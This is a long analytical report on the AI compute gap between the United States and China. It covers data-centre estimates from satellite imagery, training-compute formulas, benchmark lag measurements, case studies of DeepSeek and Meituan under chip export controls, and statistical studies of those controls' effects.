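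Chips usually lose value well before they fail. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s in 2024. Scarcity can reverse this, as it did in early 2026. The Colossus 1 lease also suggests that old chips keep much of their value when new ones are hard to get. Colossus already had 200,000 chips by 2025, so many will be at least four years old when the lease ends in 2029. But the lease has a 90-day exit, so Anthropic hasn't firmly committed to using them for that long.

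For a developer trying to keep up with rivals, the growth of everyone else's chip stock matters more than wear or rental prices. The A800s and H800s that China bought in the first year of controls equalled about 2.3% of the AI computing power sold worldwide by the end of 2024. By the end of 2025 they equalled 0.8%, assuming all of them still worked.

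## Measurements of data centres, training runs and model lag

Sales records show how many chips a company bought, but not how many it has running in one place. Satellite photographs can help estimate that number, because a large AI data centre gives off so much heat that its operator has to put cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI combines such photographs with building permits and company statements in a public database of 99 AI data centres. It estimates that the database covers about 46% of the world's working AI computing power, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

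### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the steps. An analyst looks for three things that warehouses lack: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The analyst then counts the cooling units, measures their fans and estimates how much heat each can remove, using specifications for hundreds of similar products. Two formulas turn this into a number of chips:

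*IT power = heat one unit can remove × number of units ÷ cooling overhead*

*chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)*

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. The server and network overhead allows for the other equipment each chip needs, which typically adds 74% to the chip's own power use.

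Epoch used seven cooling towers at a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, to estimate its cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure stated in a permit. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The method fails when an analyst misidentifies the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

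Photographs also can't show which chips are inside a data centre. Epoch AI usually infers this from what the owner was buying a few months earlier, and a wrong guess can change its estimate of computing capacity a lot. On 6 November 2026, Epoch cut its estimate for a Huawei site at Wuhu from 97,000 H100e to 53,000, although its estimate of the site's power barely changed (*AI data centers updates*). It had assumed the site held only Huawei's 910C chips, and now thinks most of the chips are slower, including about 84,000 Nvidia H20s.

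Company records show how many chips some American sites hold. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, listed the chips there in a filing for its share sale: two clusters of about 110,000 Blackwell chips each, and at least 220,000 more in the next phase. At 2.5 H100e per chip, these together come to 1.1 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reached the same figure for June 2026 and found enough cooling and gas turbines at the site to support it.

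### Huawei's site at Horinger

Epoch's most detailed study of a Chinese site covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) found four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. They left out another part of the campus, where similar buildings have too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. In some images, vapour hangs over the towers, or coloured smears around the fans show that they are turning. Three of the four buildings were running by August 2026, and Cottier and Bye expected the fourth to start by December.

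The cooling equipment could support 286 MW across all four buildings, but only about 76% of the server racks in the district are reportedly in use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* scales the power down to match. This gives 170 MW for the three running buildings, enough for about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these have the computing power of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

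Cottier and Bye consider the result plausible because it would take only 11% of the 910Cs that Huawei had sold. This check is weak because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips were in the buildings.

Horinger has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, based on the June figure for Colossus 2. By late November, Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1.475 million H100e, which lowers Horinger's share to 5.5%. Horinger's fourth building would bring the share back to about 7%. The building after that isn't due until early 2028, when Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100e. Horinger needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2, so Huawei uses two and a half times as much electricity for the same rated computing power.

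Horinger is probably not the largest site in China. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia, possibly ByteDance's, with an estimated 123,000 H100e. In June 2026 Epoch also listed an Alibaba site at Zhangbei with about 130,000 H100e, but Cottier and Bye don't include it among the sites likely to match Horinger.

Chinese companies may have access to larger sites abroad. One in Johor, Malaysia, had about 280,000 H100e by January 2026, but Epoch's list doesn't name its user.

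DeepSeek reportedly wants at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips for its own data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch's projections for Horinger imply that a 950DT is worth about half an H100e. DeepSeek's cluster would therefore give a single developer about 80,000 H100e, roughly as much as Horinger has now.

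### How fast the largest sites grow

Epoch found in June 2026 that the record for the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in Memphis in 2024. That pace has continued. The record rose from 100,000 H100e in September 2024 to 1.475 million in late November 2026, almost four doublings in 27 months.

Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold a year, faster than the 2.5-fold annual growth in the computing power of newly sold chips. Horinger's 81,000 H100e would have roughly matched the record in August 2024. Ulanqab's 123,000 would have been a record until February 2025, so that site is almost two years behind. The fifth-largest US site, Microsoft's in Atlanta, has 769,000 H100e, six times as many as Ulanqab.

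A developer can't necessarily use a whole site for one training run. Epoch counts buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them. SpaceX's own laboratory, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor share Colossus 2. If one of them had the whole site for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do a run of about 4.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The same calculation gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Horinger.

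Nobody has reported a run of that size on Huawei's chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that the Ascend training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips. They also found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 had been trained on Western chips. They calculated that the Ascends Huawei planned to make in 2025 could in theory perform 10²⁸ FLOP a year, but dozens of developers would share them, much of the work would be inference, and large Ascend clusters had a history of poor utilisation.

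### Estimating the compute in a training run

If a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of text used to train it, anyone can estimate the training compute:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens*

A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter it uses. Working out how to adjust those parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations, which brings the total to about six operations per parameter for each token.

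Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, in line with Meta's own figure.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would make the estimate 18 times too high. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million H800 chip-hours, which would yield about 10²⁵ FLOP at full speed. The estimate therefore implies about 33% utilisation, a normal level, which supports the estimate.

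OpenAI and xAI don't publish the training compute of their leading models, so analysts estimate it from the number of chips and the length of the run. For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the assumptions behind Epoch's cost estimate give between 1.2 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 40% utilisation.

The table's figures for OpenAI's and xAI's models come from *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch's list of the largest known training runs. The others come from applying the formula to the numbers that developers published.

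| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, no range given |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 1 to 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 3 | xAI | February 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | Outside estimate, no range given |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ | Outside estimate, no range given |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Small |
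| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 5 × 10²⁴ | Small, but omits later training stages |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Small, but omits later training stages |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 3 × 10²⁴ | Small, but omits later training stages |

The Chinese runs used about 1% as much compute as Grok 4. But they all produced open-weight models whose developers chose to publish the details, and Alibaba and ByteDance may have done larger runs for models they keep closed.

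The figures are also more than a year old. When GPT-5 came out, the largest data centre had a fifth of the computing power that Colossus 2 has now, so the largest runs of late 2026 could be several times bigger than any in the table. Chinese models have grown too. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). That total isn't enough to estimate K3's training compute, which depends on how many parameters the model uses per token and how much text Moonshot trained it on.

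### Growth before and after October 2022

Among models with published details, the gap in training compute between American and Chinese models widened only a little after the export controls of October 2022. If the controls slowed Chinese training runs, the gap should have widened. In 2022 Google's PaLM used about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GLM-130B, which Tsinghua University released four months later. In 2024 Llama 3.1 405B used almost twelve times as much as DeepSeek V3, which came out five months later.

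Growth rates for the same kind of model look worse for China. Chinese training compute grew about fourfold a year from Huawei's PanGu-α in April 2021 to GLM-130B, and from then to DeepSeek V3 it grew a little under threefold a year. American training compute grew about threefold a year from GPT-3 to PaLM and slightly faster from PaLM to Llama 3.1. With GPT-4.5 as the end point instead of Llama 3.1, the rate after PaLM was about sixfold a year.

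This looks like the effect the controls should have, but the timing may not fit. Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model from the autumn of 2021, had already used nearly as much compute as GLM-130B. If compute growth stalled between those two models, it stalled before the controls began. Because so few Chinese training runs are documented, one model can move the apparent break in the trend by a year.

Even a clear break in late 2022 would be hard to attribute to the controls, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first ones. American companies then began spending more on AI than Chinese companies could match. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford University's annual AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion. According to Epoch, the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.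 With so much less revenue, Chinese companies would probably have trained smaller models even with unrestricted access to chips. The first controls also left the A800 and H800 on sale for another year, so their main effect on training should have come after 2023.

Developers also changed their methods in the same period. DeepSeek V3 has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B but took less than a tenth of the compute to train, because it uses only a small fraction of them for each token. Slower growth in a laboratory's training compute may therefore mean that it found a training method that needs less compute, or that it ran short of chips. OpenAI's training compute fell between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, although the company was not subject to export controls.

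### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail

Analysts measure a model's lag in time by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* on 3 December 2026, using an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

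Epoch's own index combines many tests into one score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead uses data from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from those with private ones.

| Test | Models that trail | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
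| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model | 6 |
| Epoch index, January to May 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 |
| Epoch index, since 2023 | Chinese models, behind American ones | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| METR tasks, September 2026 | Open-weight models | 4.4 |
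| Epoch hacking tests, October 2026 | Open-weight models | 6 to 7 |
| 17 benchmarks, public questions | Open-weight models | 4 to 6 |
| 17 benchmarks, private questions | Open-weight models | 8 to 10 |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By Raschka's date the lag had grown by 29 days, only because no better open-weight model had come out. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

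The choice of test makes more difference. Developers can prepare for public questions by practising on similar ones or by training on a stronger model's answers to them. This is harder with private questions, which is probably why the lag on them is nearly twice as long. Epoch also found lags of six to seven months on hacking and about seven months on a furniture assembly test that requires reasoning about photographs. Three months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag in late 2026, and six or seven months is safer for work that differs from the common tests.

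Lags in points can also be hard to convert into months. Epoch equates a gap of 8 points on its index with four months. But the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take seven months. The two figures are consistent only if the leading models improved unusually fast in early 2026, or if a few large jumps distort the average.

Percentages are even less informative. Caixin Global reports that Stanford's index found a 2.7% gap between the top American and Chinese models. But when most leading models get nearly every question right, models with similar scores can differ greatly in ability. SemiAnalysis tries to avoid this problem by using different tests for each period and setting the best score to 100. By this method, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1 in December 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-4o, released seven months earlier, scored 95.5.

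Developers' own comparisons favour their models because the developers choose the tests. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for it, and beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 below both models.

### Why a large compute gap produces a short lag

Colossus 2 has about twelve times as much computing power as the site at Ulanqab. It may seem odd that Chinese models are only months behind, but rapid growth turns even a large ratio into a fairly short time. If both sides grow at the same rate,

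*lag in years = log(compute gap) ÷ log(yearly growth)*

The largest sites grow 3.3-fold a year, so a twelvefold gap in site size corresponds to a lag of 25 months. Better training methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. If both sides have the same methods, the leader's effective compute grows about tenfold a year, and the same twelvefold gap corresponds to a lag of only 13 months.

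That is still longer than most of the measured lags. By the same formula, a seven-month lag implies a gap of only about fourfold, and a three-month lag implies less than twofold. Chinese developers can narrow the gap by renting chips abroad, which a comparison of sites inside each country leaves out. They can also learn from published research and through distillation, which means training on the answers of American models.

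American laboratories use much of their advantage in computing power to run experiments and serve customers, which may do little to raise their best model's score. A Chinese laboratory that matches that score may still be unable to serve as many people.

A large supply of chips doesn't guarantee a good model. Amazon owns several of the world's largest data centres and faces no export controls, but on Artificial Analysis's index its open-weight model, Ergo, is three months further behind the frontier than Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon may have used much less compute on Ergo than it could have, since Anthropic uses many of its chips.

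The measured lag may also be too short because it is counted from the day a closed model became available to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic kept its model private for three months longer than Moonshot did before release, a measured lag of three months would mean an actual lag of six.

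## Case reports from Chinese developers

Case reports can show how a developer coped with a shortage of chips, which isn't clear from a benchmark lag of a few months. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and publishes unusually detailed papers about its models.

### DeepSeek's first chips

DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, uses AI to trade shares and began collecting chips long before it worked on language models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said it had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. *The Madness of High-Flyer*, a 2023 Chinese profile by 暗涌Waves, describes a later cluster of about 10,000 A100s that cost 1 billion yuan. High-Flyer owned that many by mid-2022, a few months before the first American controls. Only four other companies in China had as many, all large technology firms, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future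 of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China for a year. CSIS reports that American officials expected the October 2022 rule to leave China with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny fuses, which it can blow after manufacture to switch off defective parts. It blew fuses on A100s to slow their links to other chips and sold them as A800s. The H800 needed only minor redesign. Officials realised by December 2022 that the rule wasn't working as intended, but didn't change it until October 2023.

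According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days. Later stages brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous sources, estimated in early 2025 that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had 10,000 A100s, 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s, and that the servers cost $1.63 billion.

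Selling H100s to China was never legal, so DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any it had. The analyst Ben Thompson thinks DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s, because so much of the model's engineering suits chips with slow links between them. CSIS finds this convincing, but notes that it doesn't rule out DeepSeek having other chips.

V3 needed so little compute that DeepSeek might have been able to train it without H800s. Even at 20% utilisation, the hedge fund High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s could have done the same arithmetic in about two months, if the fund could have spared them all.

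### How DeepSeek worked around slow links

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and the model sends each token to eight of them. DeepSeek spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so tokens had to travel to their experts and the results back. This traffic took about as long as the calculations, so chips that did one and then the other would have spent about half their time waiting.

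Nvidia had slowed the links inside each server, which carried 160 gigabytes a second in DeepSeek's cluster. The network between servers carried only 50, but that was ordinary equipment, which H100 clusters used too. DeepSeek's paper describes three main ways of reducing the delay:

- **Fewer trips between servers.** For each token, the model adds up the scores of the most suitable experts on each server, picks the four best servers and chooses all eight experts from those. The token travels to each server once, and the faster internal links pass it on to the right chips. It therefore makes at most four trips over the slow network, instead of up to eight. DeepSeek calculated that it could have used 13 experts per token for the same communication cost.
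- **Calculating while data travels.** Training passes text forward through the layers to make predictions, then backward to work out corrections. DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that the chips calculate for one while the other's data is on its way. Since the traffic took as long as the calculations, hiding it could almost halve the time for those steps. In return, the cluster has to store two copies of the parameters, and 20 of each chip's 132 processing units do nothing but move data.
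- **Smaller numbers.** Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 speeds up calculation and also halves the data that tokens carry to their experts. But 8-bit numbers cover a narrow range, so one extreme value can make the others inaccurate. DeepSeek gave small groups of values their own scales, and regularly moved running totals into more precise arithmetic. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit numbers.

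*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's chip-hours with the 30.84 million H100-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. Almost all of the difference comes from V3 using fewer parameters per token. The work on links between chips kept the extra traffic from cancelling out that saving, but it didn't make the H800s unusually productive. Both companies got about a third of their chips' rated 16-bit speed, although DeepSeek did most of its calculations in the faster 8-bit format.

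US congressman John Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's technical support helped DeepSeek get more out of its H800s for R1, the reasoning model that followed V3, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

For its next model, V4, DeepSeek dropped the four-server limit and divided the experts into small groups, so that chips can work on one group while tokens travel to the next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that this made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong systems without it, and that DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The paper also calculates that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support about 6 × 10¹² FLOP per second of computing, and that faster links bring little benefit beyond that. At that ratio, the H800's slowed internal links could keep up with almost 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the full rated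 speed of an H100. The link-speed limit in the 2022 rule was therefore not much of an obstacle for models designed this way.

### The delay before V4

In 2024 Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek released V3 seven months after V2, but took another sixteen months to release a preview of V4, in April 2026.

ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* translates an explanation by Zhou Xinyu, a reporter for the Chinese outlet 36Kr. Zhou attributes the model's delay to moving the training software from Nvidia to Huawei's Ascend chips, and to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. In mid-2025 the company had a fairly serious training failure. An insider said the company was adapting to different chips at the time, and that staff disagreed about the direction of training. The move to Ascend may have caused the failure, but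 this account doesn't separate the effect of the move from that of the disagreements.

DeepSeek trained the larger version, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens, and the smaller V4-Flash on 32 trillion. Unlike the V3 paper, the V4 paper doesn't say which chips it used for training, as CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* points out. Others have given conflicting accounts:

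- Huawei said that its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash, as Baptista reported for Reuters on the day of the release. Huawei didn't say which part, and DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.
- Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek itself said it had trained the model on Ascends. This goes further than Baptista's report or DeepSeek's paper.
- The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Blackwells. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the chips first went into data centres in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After inspectors had checked the sites, smugglers took the equipment apart and shipped it to China.
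- A senior Trump administration official also said that DeepSeek had used Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia, but wouldn't say how the government knew (Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026)).
- Kumar and Sahu, in *From Chips to LLMs*, cite unnamed sources who suggest a mix of H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910Cs.

Several of these accounts could be true at once, since a developer can use different chips for different stages. V4-Pro's training run was also small enough that DeepSeek could have done it entirely on chips it had bought legally by October 2023, if SemiAnalysis is right about how many it had. V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, so its pre-training took about 10²⁵ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At the rate DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10,000 H800s could have done that in about five weeks.

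DeepSeek has been more open about the shortage of chips for serving users. It said that V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", and that the price could fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers. V4-Pro uses only about four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash, so the extra computing alone doesn't explain the price difference.

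### The leaked investor meeting

Apparent minutes of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors spread online in July 2026. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* summarises a copy seen by the Chinese news outlet Yicai. In it, Liang attributes all the differences between DeepSeek and American companies in talent, models and applications to differences in computing power. He says DeepSeek trails the American leaders by 12 to 18 months and has about a twentieth of their computing power. It has the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which arrived in the previous two months.

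According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". Liang considered Huawei's latest systems comparable to Nvidia's in performance and price, and saw production capacity as the main constraint.

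Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when Zhang wrote about them. But DeepSeek then suspended a new funding round, partly because the online reports frustrated Liang, according to sources quoted in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026). This makes a complete forgery unlikely, but individual figures could still be wrong. Liang was also raising money, partly for computing power, and so had a reason to blame DeepSeek's lag on a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's own V4 paper estimates a lag of only three to six months on reasoning tests.

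The figure of 20,000 chips is hard to reconcile with earlier estimates. If most of them arrived in mid-2026, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before that, but the fleet SemiAnalysis described in early 2025 comes to about 28,000 H100e. Either one figure is wrong, or High-Flyer keeps many of the chips for its own use.

Another claim in the minutes looks exaggerated. Liang says the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters per token, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford to train one even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power. At V3's cost per operation, training such a model on 35 trillion tokens would cost about $280 million. Experiments might raise the total tenfold, to about $2.8 billion, which is still less than half of the new funding. Liang may have been assuming much more training data or much more expensive chips. A shortage of chips seems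 a more likely obstacle than a shortage of money, as Liang had said in 2024.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) tests Liang's reported claim that 16,000 Ascends equal about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The ratio is reasonable for inference, where Nvidia's GB300 does about three times as much work as an Ascend 950DT. For training, however, Cunningham estimates that one GB300 does as much work as eight to ten Ascends. DeepSeek's 16,000 Ascends would then equal 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s, or about 4,000 to 5,000 H100s. That is at least twice the computing power of the cluster that trained V3, but tiny by American standards.

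Huawei's Ascend chips could still help with training indirectly. Cunningham estimates that DeepSeek processes 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day for paying customers, and that 16,000 Ascends running mostly V4-Flash could handle 11 to 17 trillion. DeepSeek could move this work to the Ascends and keep its Nvidia chips for training.

### Training on Chinese chips

The largest known training run on Chinese chips was by Meituan, a company best known for food delivery. In June 2026 it disclosed that it had used more than 50,000 domestic accelerators to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on over 35 trillion tokens. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token, so the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly as much as V4-Pro.

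Meituan didn't name the chips, but said they had less memory than an H800. This rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. Memory became the main bottleneck. Meituan divided the work among the chips in six ways and connected groups of up to 48 machines with fast links, which raised pre-training speed by about 30%. It said it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

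Meituan didn't disclose how long the run took. Cunningham estimates about 33 days, assuming that the chips reached 30% utilisation while working and lost some time to failures and other delays. On that estimate, LongCat took almost 15 times as many chip-hours as V3 for three times as much computation, so each chip did about a fifth as much work per hour as one of DeepSeek's H800s. In third-party tests, LongCat performs around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models.

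Huawei reported the 30% figure for a run of its own Pangu Ultra model on about 6,000 Ascends. Other developers use Ascends only for the later stages of training. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), for example, covers post-training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system. Post-training, which refines a model that has already learned from text, suits Huawei's chips because much of it involves generating answers, the same kind of work as inference.

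Chinese developers seem to prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token. If Moonshot trained it on as much text as Meituan used for LongCat, the run took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Cunningham calculates that 50,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for that run, with a range of 33 to 146 days. The same number of Nvidia GB300s could theoretically finish it in about five days.

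A developer might accept that delay for the final run, but most of the computing for a new model goes into experiments, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next. Chinese developers also can't easily make up the difference by combining chips from several domestic makers, because the chips use different software, chip-to-chip links and number formats.

### Did the controls fail?

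Some analysts take these cases as evidence that export controls don't work. Kumar and Sahu argue that the gap in chips between the United States and China has grown while the gap in models has shrunk, so better hardware isn't giving the United States better models. Part of their evidence is the 2.7% gap in Stanford's index, which can hide large differences in ability. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* argues more modestly that even the most effective controls can't completely stop progress. Few defenders of the controls would disagree, since they hope to slow China down.

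CSIS sees DeepSeek's success as largely a delayed effect of the badly designed 2022 export rule. V3 fits this explanation very well, since DeepSeek was able to get H800s only because of a gap in that rule.

Meituan used no Nvidia chips for LongCat, which seems to make it a counterexample, but its cluster may still have depended on foreign parts. If the accelerators were Ascend 910Bs, many of them probably contain TSMC processors and Samsung memory from Huawei's stockpiles, which may have been bought before the rules barred such sales or in breach of them. A similar run on chips made entirely in China would be much stronger evidence that the controls have failed.

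The cases also don't show what these companies would have done with more chips. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that developers spend any savings from better methods on training smarter models. If he is right, DeepSeek would have used the same methods to train a larger V3 with ten times as many chips. That is also the simplest explanation for why Liang complains about not having enough chips, even though his company is famous for needing few.

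The evidence favours CSIS's explanation for V3 but is less clear for the models of 2026. By then a large Chinese company could do a run of 10²⁵ FLOP without Nvidia chips, though it would need many chips and a lot of electricity. The largest developers had passed ten times that amount, 10²⁶ FLOP, by 2025, and no Chinese company has reported a run of that size on domestic chips.

These cases probably make the controls look weaker than they are, because companies publish papers about the models they finish. From the start, DeepSeek could use the computing power and research budget of its parent, High-Flyer, which was one of only five companies in China with 10,000 A100s. A start-up founded in 2023 without such a parent may have given up on training large models, leaving it with no model to write a paper about. Even DeepSeek's failed training run became public only because reporters were following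 the company closely.

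## Statistical comparisons before and after controls

One company's history can't show how it would have done without export controls. To estimate that, economists often use a method called difference-in-differences. They measure how much a restricted group changed after a rule and subtract the change in a similar group that the rule didn't cover:

*effect = change in the restricted group − change in the unrestricted group*

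Suppose that after a chip ban, average training compute at one country's laboratories rises from 10 units to 30, while at similar laboratories in a country without a ban it rises from 10 to 50. The restricted laboratories gain 20 units less, and the method attributes that difference to the ban. Looking only at the restricted laboratories would miss this effect, because their compute still rises.

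Comparing changes in restricted and unrestricted laboratories isolates the effect of a ban only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the groups were moving in parallel before the ban. They also have to choose between measuring changes in units and in percentages. If restricted laboratories went from 10 units to 30 and unrestricted ones from 20 to 60, a comparison in units would show a loss of 20, even though both groups tripled. In a field that grows as fast as AI, this choice can determine whether a study finds an effect.

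### Studies of AI itself

*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to this report's subject. It examines activity on GitHub, a code-sharing website, around the passage of the CHIPS and Science Act, a subsidy law, in August 2022 and the chip export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. It counts forks, which are copies of a project that programmers make in their own accounts. Around these dates, weekly forks of the average language-model project rose by 0.143 among programmers associated with China and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The study uses projects unrelated to language models as a second comparison group, to check whether programmers associated with China had become more active in general.

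The weak point in Jin and colleagues' comparison is that they inferred nationality from the time of day. They counted every fork made between midnight and 6 p.m. as Chinese and the rest as American. GitHub records times in UTC, so the "Chinese" hours include the whole European working day and the morning in New York. If interest in language models rose evenly at all hours and in all countries, the Chinese count would rise three times as much as the American one. The measured ratio is about twelve, so misclassification probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But DeepSeek also released V3 in the same month as the December 2024 rule, which could have drawn Chinese programmers to language-model projects even without the rule.

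The study's other evidence has no real comparison group. Releases of Chinese open-weight models rose quickly after 2022, but so did interest in language models everywhere after ChatGPT. Jin and colleagues also counted AI papers about saving computing power, for example by compressing a model or adjusting only a small part of it. Chinese institutions' lead over American ones in such papers grew after October 2022. They interpret this as a change in emphasis, but they compared numbers of papers, not shares of each country's research. If China publishes 100 such papers a quarter and the United States 80, and both numbers double, the gap grows from 20 to 40 even if neither country's emphasis changed.

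The study therefore shows that the changes came after the controls, but it describes them only as "associated" with American policy. If the controls did cause the changes, they encouraged Chinese companies to publish models that small open-source projects can adapt.

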